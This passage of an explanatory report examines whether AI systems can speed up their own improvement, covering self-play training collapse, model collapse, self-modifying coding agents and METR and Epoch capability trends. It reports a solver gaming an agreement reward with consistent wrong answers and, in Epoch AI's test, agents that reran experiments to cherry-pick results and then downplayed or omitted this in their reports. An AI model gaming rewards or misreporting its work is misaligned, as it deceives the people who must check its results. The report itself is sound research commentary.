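With the filter, the solver learned under every reward tested, including one that never used a true answer, but without it every version collapsed. When the reward was based on agreement, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and within about 200 steps its reward was near the maximum while its accuracy was near zero. Training also collapsed when the reward used true outputs, because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output varied from run to run, such as those that print an unordered set.

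To check this explanation, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always return one definite integer. Solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy even without a filter, but those rewarded for agreement still collapsed.

Surprisingly, giving the proposer access to true answers made the collapse happen faster when the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no filter. Pu and colleagues think this is because the proposer wrote clean, well-structured tasks, on which the solver could more easily reach a consensus, right or wrong. The final accuracies were almost the same with or without that access.

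The researchers also let a proportion of bad programs through. At 5%, the solver's reward began to diverge from its accuracy in training, but its test score barely changed. As the proportion rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy on the practised task fell from 65% to 0.4%. An average over several tasks still looked good, so a team watching only that average could have missed the collapse.

Even with the strict filter, the solver stagnated after about step 440. It had learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were usable, mostly because the rest were no longer at a suitable difficulty. Loosening the filter to admit more tasks made things worse, even when Pu and colleagues first waited until the model had been stable for 150 steps.

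### Can a closed loop create information?

There is also a theoretical objection to self-generated training, which is that a closed loop cannot add information. Wang and colleagues state it formally. Let *P*ₜ be the model's weights after round *t* and *X* the ability or knowledge it is trying to acquire. If the model generates all its own data and marks, the new weights depend only on the old weights and on random choices unrelated to *X*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

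*I*(*P*ₜ₊₁; *X*) ≤ *I*(*P*ₜ; *X*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Whatever the training method, the model cannot end a round with more information about *X* than it had at the start. If its training data never mentioned the height of a newly surveyed mountain, no amount of self-questioning will reveal it.

The usual reply is that information can be present without being usable. The rules of chess take a few pages, and they determine the best move in every position. A complete list of best moves would therefore add no information in Shannon's sense, but nobody can find those moves just by reading the rules. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games to learn to play well from them. Mutual information doesn't measure this kind of progress, because it measures uncertainty for an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could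 work out every best move from the rules, so both sides of the inequality are zero. The same is true of any mathematical result that follows from known axioms.

Liu and colleagues explain how a loop can exploit this gap by using calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. A proposer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the product, so it knows the answer to a problem it could not have solved. For certain functions of this kind, a learner with limited computing time is provably more uncertain when working backwards than forwards, and the difference grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the input's length. The gap must still suit the solver, because if it is too wide, the answers look like noise and the solver learns nothing.

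The theorem therefore limits what a model can learn about the world in a closed loop, but it does not show that reasoning must level off. It also does not explain the decline in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, because their bare loop received correct answers from outside, which violates the theorem's central assumption. Poor filtering and loss of variety better explain the declines researchers have observed.

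### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had generated. The models lost rare features of the original data first, and eventually their output bore little resemblance to it.

Errors can build up when a program learns from its own output. Suppose a program estimates a population's variance from ten measurements, generates ten new measurements from that estimate, and repeats the process. If it averages the squared distances from the sample mean, each estimate is on average 10% too low. The shortfalls compound, so after twenty generations the expected variance is only 12% of the original.

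Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this happens when each generation's data replaces the last. If developers add the generated data to the original data instead, the errors stay bounded. This is a good answer to the claim that synthetic data must ruin future models, since companies have no reason to throw away human text. It matters less for the argument that models can keep improving by setting themselves harder problems. Keeping the original data can prevent a decline, but it supplies nothing new because it is the same in every round.

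Unlike the experiments on model collapse, self-play uses a verifier that discards some of the bad output. This can offset the build-up of errors, but the model can still lose correct methods it rarely uses.

### Whether any remedy makes the gains grow

Liu and colleagues propose three changes, though they have not tested whether these prevent the levelling off. The first is uneven co-evolution of the proposer, solver and verifier. Writing and checking problems is often easier than solving them, so a weaker proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. The solver's new ability must then be used to improve the other two roles, for example by having the solver turn working programs into new questions. Current systems do this unreliably, even when one model plays every role.

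The second change is to increase the model's capacity. A model of fixed size can learn only so much, and a limit on the length of its reasoning can make it fail problems it would otherwise solve. Developers could add weights or allow longer reasoning as training proceeds. The third is to bring in outside information by having the proposer look up documents that address the solver's current failures. This requires a model to identify gaps in its own knowledge, which Liu and colleagues consider very difficult.

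These suggestions are sensible, but more capacity requires more compute, and the third change requires new material. A loop that needed these changes to accelerate would not be self-sustaining.

In the best comparison of existing methods, Wang and colleagues ran six of them for fifteen rounds on the same model with 4 billion weights. STaR trains a model on its own successful solutions. The scores are percentages on competition mathematics.

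| Method | Peak score | Round of peak | Score after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 43.0 | 4 | 28.9 |
| STaR | 45.4 | 9 | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 47.6 | 7 | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 | 9 | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 | 9 | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 | 8 | 45.5 |

Every method beat the bare loop, peaked later and then declined less, but all of them did decline. R-Diverse, designed to sustain R-Zero's gains, peaked 1.2 points higher than R-Zero but one round earlier. No method solved even half the test problems, so the test's maximum score did not limit the results.

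Wang and colleagues' own system, ATRI, gives more weight to novel examples and stops training once the information gain has stayed low for two rounds. On a wider set of mathematics tests, it averaged 53.6, compared with 50.2 without these two features. Most of the difference came from stopping, which preserves past gains but does not produce larger ones. Adding outside questions that resembled the model's failures raised the average by another 2.1 points.

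Some researchers regard collapse as an engineering problem. Chen and colleagues cite work that traces one failure of self-trained reasoning to unbalanced data and overthinking, both of which developers can fix. The experiments support this view of collapse. Strict filtering kept Pu and colleagues' system stable, and R-Few prevented the runaway growth in question length. Published remedies have raised the plateau and often delayed it, but none has made gains grow from one round to the next.

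Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so much larger models may behave differently. The larger software-bug system was still improving when its short run ended, but it drew on real code repositories, which gave it outside information that a closed loop would lack.

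## AI systems that improve their own code and training methods

In the research loop, AI systems work on training methods or on the software around a model that lets it use tools. A system that gets better at solving problems may be no better at producing its successor, but one that improves the process of improvement could make every later round more productive. Researchers have tested parts of this loop in controlled experiments.

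### From proof to testing

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides which rewrites to make. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own code and its goal. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs. The machine changes its code only after proving that

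*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(keep searching)

where *u* is the total reward the machine can expect from then on. The right-hand side includes the value of any rewrites it might find later. If a change would bring a 5% gain today but provably rule out a 50% gain tomorrow, the machine leaves its code alone.

If the axioms are true, no rewrite lowers the Gödel machine's expected reward, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the gain will be large or that the next proof will come sooner. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some useful rewrites may have no proof.

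*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) illustrates a more practical difficulty using the example of a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running software. A tool for running tests should help such an agent, but it may confuse it instead, depending on how the model was trained. Nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen. It is much easier to add the tool and see whether the agent solves more problems.

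### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system changes only the code around a language model, such as its tools and working instructions, which engineers call the harness. The model's weights stay fixed. The process starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps 80 times:

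1. A selection rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

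The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. Some of the new features were simple, such as viewing a file by line number instead of all at once. Others changed how the agent worked, such as attempting a task several times and using a model to pick the best attempt.

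Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, performed worse than their parents but later led to better agents. The run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving the agents.

They also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from those on the full benchmark. The last column is for SWE-bench.

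| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that can edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The second row shows whether the agents became better at making improvements. When the original agent made every edit, scores rose early but soon tapered off. Letting improved agents do the editing added 11 points on SWE-bench and produced about 41 working children out of 80, compared with 26 when the original agent did it. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

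There was some recursive improvement, but the archive of earlier agents mattered more. Removing it lowered the SWE-bench score by 27 points, and agents that edited themselves without an archive produced working child agents no more often than the original agent did. When an agent damages its own editing tools, the next repair is harder, but the archive lets the search go back to an undamaged ancestor.

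The gains also depended on the model inside the harness. The best SWE-bench agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its code also raised the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, code that evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by little more than a point each. Some of the self-edits probably made up for a weakness in one model and would be of little use to a successor without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed model limits the system, and suggest letting future versions rewrite the script that trains the model, which would be far more expensive.

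### Editing the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at editing itself. Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that this is not always true, and built the Huxley–Gödel Machine around a different measure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes its search as guided by "clade-level metaproductivity", which combines the scores of an agent and all its descendants (its clade). By this measure, an agent that scores 35% but whose descendants average 48% is a better parent than one that scores 45% but whose descendants average 40%. Arguments that self-improvement will accelerate depend on agents getting better at producing improved agents. This measure comes closer to capturing that ability than a coding score does, but it can be estimated only once an agent has descendants.

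In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the human-written rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Such a system could, for example, start keeping a record of failed edits and consult it before trying another.

A system that can edit its own method may make compounding gains, but it could also rewrite the method many times without finding a better one. Chen and colleagues mention research on "scientific amnesia", in which an AI system's results improve from one research campaign to the next but the system accumulates no knowledge about how to do research. To detect compounding, researchers would have to give early and late versions of a system the same starting point and budget, then compare how much each version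 improved on that starting point.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that carries out hundreds of model-written ideas in parallel and measures the results. A search that built on the best ideas cut the time for a small pretraining task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the idea-writing model on the measured results. This improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model converged on simple ideas that reliably worked. Self-trained mathematics models lose variety in much the same way, but the loss is probably worse for research, where one excellent idea matters more than many adequate ones.

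### Savings in Google's own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has improved the training of the Gemini models it runs on. An engineer gives it a program and an automatic way to score changes. The Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program tests them, and the best versions go into the prompt for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work of multiplying large grids of numbers, an operation used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster on average but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the operation takes up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

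This is a complete research loop, since Gemini helped make training later Gemini models cheaper, but it is a weak one. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at a company of Google's size, but it equals about four days of ordinary progress if algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for one fixed target. DeepMind called the gains moderate and noted that improvements take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

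### Anthropic's two experiments

Anthropic has measured much larger gains on a smaller problem. It gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast as the original in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast as the original in April 2026.

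Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, and calls Claude's performance on this part of research superhuman. The estimate doesn't cover how far a researcher would get in a month, so it can't be used to express the 52-fold result as months of human work. The test shows that successive models became much better at optimising training code. That improvement had several causes, including human research, more compute and Claude's contributions. The same skill wouldn't make a frontier training run 52 times as fast, because engineers have usually removed the obvious waste from code that is so expensive to run.

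The second experiment gave Claude more freedom. Anthropic asked a group of agents how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem people will face if they have to train systems whose work they can't fully check. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with one another. Their score was the share of a performance gap they recovered:

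(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, working for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the people, and using about $18,000 of compute. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, the researchers' result would be 64.6% and the agents' would be 79.4%.

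This is one of the best results so far for automated research, but the method did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Even with a score close to the ceiling, the agents may have found a method that worked mainly on the models and data they tested. Neither experiment fed its results back into the agents that produced them, so neither tests whether such gains compound.

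### Rediscovering a human idea

In a harder test, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers that their models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

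The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent started from a strong existing method and had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments, with no internet access. Owen and Bye say Sol's figure would be 35% on a generous assessment. But Sol's method slowed training down, and most of its advantage disappeared when they compared models that had trained for about the same time. The rest seemed to come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

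Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about one and a half points above its true level. Fable 5 wrote during its work that some repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A research loop that accepted such reports would build on improvements that didn't exist, so people would have to check everything.

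Before Epoch AI finished its report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the published method, while Claude Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to reconstruct it after several bad results. Having the right idea was not enough for either model to match the original. Owen and Bye note that the scores are still far better than models would have achieved a year earlier. They have tested only one human method so far, and another might have been easier to rediscover.

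Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used no target score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They explain in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify. They instead gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors review what it produced.

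The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for running the model, extra credits for experiments and full internet access. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without help. Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had chosen its results after the fact.

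Each agent spent less than half its budget. They struggled to decide which hypothesis deserved a week of computing and to recognise when an approach had failed. Automated reviewers caught many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents largely failed to fix them and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the agents' own reviews of one paper never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision.

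### Why more spending buys less

If one AI agent can match a researcher for a day, a thousand agents might match a thousand researchers. METR tested how far extra spending on agents helps, using the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR noted that by April 2026, four recent records were credited to AI agents.

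In a July 2026 report, METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than humans on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one. From interviews with two leading contestants and estimates for other entries, METR calculated that a 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a March 2026 record.

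GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have brought about 4%. The newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount. An agent that gains half a percent from its first $1,000 would need another $1,000 for the next half percent, then $2,000, then $4,000.

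For people, by contrast, a 1% gain took about the same amount of work throughout as contestants halved the training time from three minutes to one and a half, which surprised METR. The dollar figures are much less certain, partly because they leave out time spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one contestant put at about 500 hours over a year. Opus 4.8's horizon is $14,400 if a 1% gain costs $10,000 of human work, but only $120 if it costs $1,000.

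*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains the falling returns by comparing an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly clears every branch it can reach, after which a second robot of the same height is useless. A person with a ladder is slower but can reach the higher branches. A company would therefore get the most for its money by using agents first and people afterwards.

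On this view, each new generation of AI finds improvements that earlier ones could not, so progress jumps and then plateaus. The LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a small example, in which Claude Fable 5 beat the record for training an image classifier quickly, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. With new models arriving every few months, overall progress could look smooth even if each model soon stopped finding improvements. This view leaves out the possibility that people's discoveries can also open up new work for agents.

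Falling returns today don't rule out acceleration later. METR notes that if agents' returns stop falling faster than people's, the two curves may never cross. There would then be no expenditure horizon, and by many definitions AI research would be automated. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post about Cunningham and Shetty's work, argues that experiments on current agents may therefore reveal little about what fully automated research would do. Current agents are also changing quickly, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

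### What divides the successes from the failures

Agents do best when a computer can score each attempt quickly. Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning the code for a small model by hand, then left an agent to work on it. Over about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11%. Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever there is an objective measure. However, The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* also quotes a warning that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

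Epoch AI's test also had a clear score, so a clear score alone isn't enough. The computing time each attempt takes also matters. A NanoGPT run takes about a fifth of an hour of processor time, so 3,000 hours allows almost 16,000 runs, and an agent can make progress even if nearly all of them fail. Runs in the kind of training that Epoch AI tested take much longer, so an agent has to choose its experiments well. Epoch AI's test also required the agent to find a new method, whereas most of Karpathy's gains came from adjusting existing settings.

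Gains also depend on how well optimized the starting point is. Anthropic's speed-up test begins with code that has a lot of waste to remove, while METR's agents began with code that dozens of contestants had already improved. But heavily tuned work can still have easy gains left. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had an agent search for the best mixture of training data for a model that handles images and text. With 11,000 hours on H100 chips, the agent raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating a mixture that people had developed using more than 200,000 hours. Automated search suits this problem because there are a huge number of possible mixtures and each one gets a score.

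The clearest failures came when agents had to judge what was worth trying. Anthropic has some evidence that this ability is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, these results don't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, and the rise between models is more meaningful than either figure.

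Agents don't always do well at routine engineering either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports internal figures in which agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models, even though a computer can test whether such code works and how fast it is.

Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun gives some reason to doubt this. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. By contrast, a human contestant's new method for updating weights, Muon, cut the training time by 21% in one step in October 2024. Developers have since used it to train models with a trillion weights.

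## Whether AI capability curves bend upward

Most experiments with AI researchers are small and last days or weeks. If AI is speeding up its own development, the models that companies release should eventually improve by more each time or arrive sooner. METR and Epoch AI each maintain a long-running measure of AI ability that can be used to look for such a change.

### How METR builds a time horizon

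METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and AI research, and a computer can score all of them. Some take a person seconds, such as identifying the shell script among four file names. Others take a working day, such as making a financial trading simulator run 30 times faster. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on most of the 170 tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. Each model tried every task about eight times.

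A model succeeds less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to its results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *h* and *β* are fitted for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon might therefore succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and, by the symmetry of the curve, 20% of ten-hour ones.

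The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it, and a model usually finishes much faster than a person would. It is also an average over varied tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks near that length, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

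The people METR timed were also new to each project. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. A 16-hour horizon might therefore equal one to three hours of work for someone who knows the project well.

### The trend and the limits of the task set

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Among the 2024 models alone, it appeared to double every 143 days.

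In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set and recalculated the trend. METR reused its old estimates for pre-2023 models. The table gives doubling times in days.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On the revised tasks, the horizon has doubled roughly every four months since 2023 and every three since 2024. Both columns show faster growth in more recent periods, which looks like acceleration, but revising the tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, with mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which increased the estimated growth between them.

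METR added the last model in this series, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none is much longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on five of the 31. If a model passes most of them, a few lucky or unlucky results can move its horizon by many hours. The top of the interval for Mythos is more than six times the bottom, which equals almost a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

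Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

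### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is informative for only a short time. At first every model scores near zero, and a year or two later the best models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to cover a longer period. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and models B and C both took a hard one. B's results show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can go on the same scale without having taken the same test.

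Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the underlying formula:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, as in METR's curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute. Epoch AI stretches the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

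A single overall score inevitably hides differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on real software issues than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images.

Epoch AI first reported that the best ECI score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The METR series also sped up, by about 40%, in October 2024. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to other models. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the others.

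### The same progress on three scales

Ho and colleagues also found that a model's capability score predicts its time horizon fairly well:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, and the best models were improving by 0.55 a year. The table extends that steady rise over three years. The last column shows scores on an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.15 and *α* = 4.

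| Years after GPT-4 | Capability score | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 10% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 90% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 99% |

The capability score rises in a straight line. The time horizon multiplies by 7.6 each year, so it gains 25 minutes in the first year and 24 hours in the third. Progress on the benchmark seems to stall in the third year. Someone could use the same models to argue that AI is advancing steadily, accelerating or hitting a wall.

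METR's horizon can therefore rise exponentially while the ECI rises steadily. If the relationship between the two holds, the ECI line would have to bend upward for the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. Epoch AI and METR look for such a bend to judge whether progress has accelerated.

An upward bend in a capability curve shows acceleration only if each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability meets this condition. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so they cannot settle whether ability is accelerating.

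The time horizon has an uneven stretch of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks longer than those in the current set could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one. However, METR's published horizons almost exactly match the ability scores in Nguyen and Fithian's model, so the flat stretch probably doesn't explain why METR's trend steepened in 2024.

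Lewis's objection is harder to answer for the ECI. Reasoning models made nearly all of their faster progress above 137 points, a level other models barely reached. If points above 137 are easier to gain, the steeper line might not reflect faster progress. Reasoning models' early lead doesn't depend on the scale, though. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model had a higher estimated score until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later.

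### A jump, a steeper line or a continuing curve

A model may score above the trend for at least three reasons. Progress may have jumped once and then continued at the old pace. The pace may have risen once and then stayed constant. Or the pace may keep rising, as it would in an accelerating feedback loop. The table shows how far a model would be above an old trend of 14 points a year in each case, with numbers chosen so that all three cases match at four months.

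| Months after the change | One-off jump | Pace doubles once | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 18.7 |
| 12 | 4.7 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

A single release at four months can't distinguish these cases. Two later releases are enough to draw a new line, and a third can test it. To show that the pace keeps rising, researchers need to compare at least three successive periods. Real scores are also noisy. Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record score extends roughly three to five points either side of its trend. Record scores have come a little less than eight weeks apart on average, so telling a jump from a doubled pace would probably take about five of them, or nearly nine months, and a milder change would take longer to detect.

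Detecting an acceleration sooner brings more false alarms. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but they also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. When they applied the method to real models, they estimated that progress after April 2024 was 1.95 times as fast as before, just below their threshold for an acceleration. The first reasoning models came out five months later, in September. The method can fit a change in pace but not a sudden jump in capability, so a jump in September may have caused it to date the change too early.

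Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each one to the results of earlier models and tested its predictions for models released over the next six months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend continuously did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact shape.

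Later scores show little sign of further upward bending. The best ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and by 14.9 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Uncertainty about Fable 5's score alone puts the second rate anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year, a range that allows a modest acceleration but not a doubling. No model in Epoch AI's data beat Fable 5 between June and mid-August.

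METR compared hyperbolic and exponential fits to its own data up to March 2025 and found the exponential much better. It also sees no sign of the eventual slowdown of an S-shaped curve, but the early part of such a curve looks exponential too.

Some forecasters still expect faster-than-exponential growth, for a reason unrelated to automated research. A model that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks may need few new skills for one that takes several months. If so, the horizon could keep doubling faster and faster. A reader of Benjamin Todd's essay on recent progress objected that this isn't true of junior programmers, since someone who can build a large feature in a few weeks is not automatically ready to direct a million-line project for years.

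### Causes other than self-improvement

The acceleration of 2024 probably came too early for automated research to have caused it. METR estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, had a time horizon of about six minutes. Models may already have helped to write training problems for their successors, but developers have not disclosed how much.

Larger-scale reinforcement learning is a better explanation. Epoch AI notes that around the time progress sped up, developers began using more of it and giving models more compute to reason before answering. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. A fourth, based on the WeirdML test, which allows five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly improved the skills it trained, although Epoch AI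 had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

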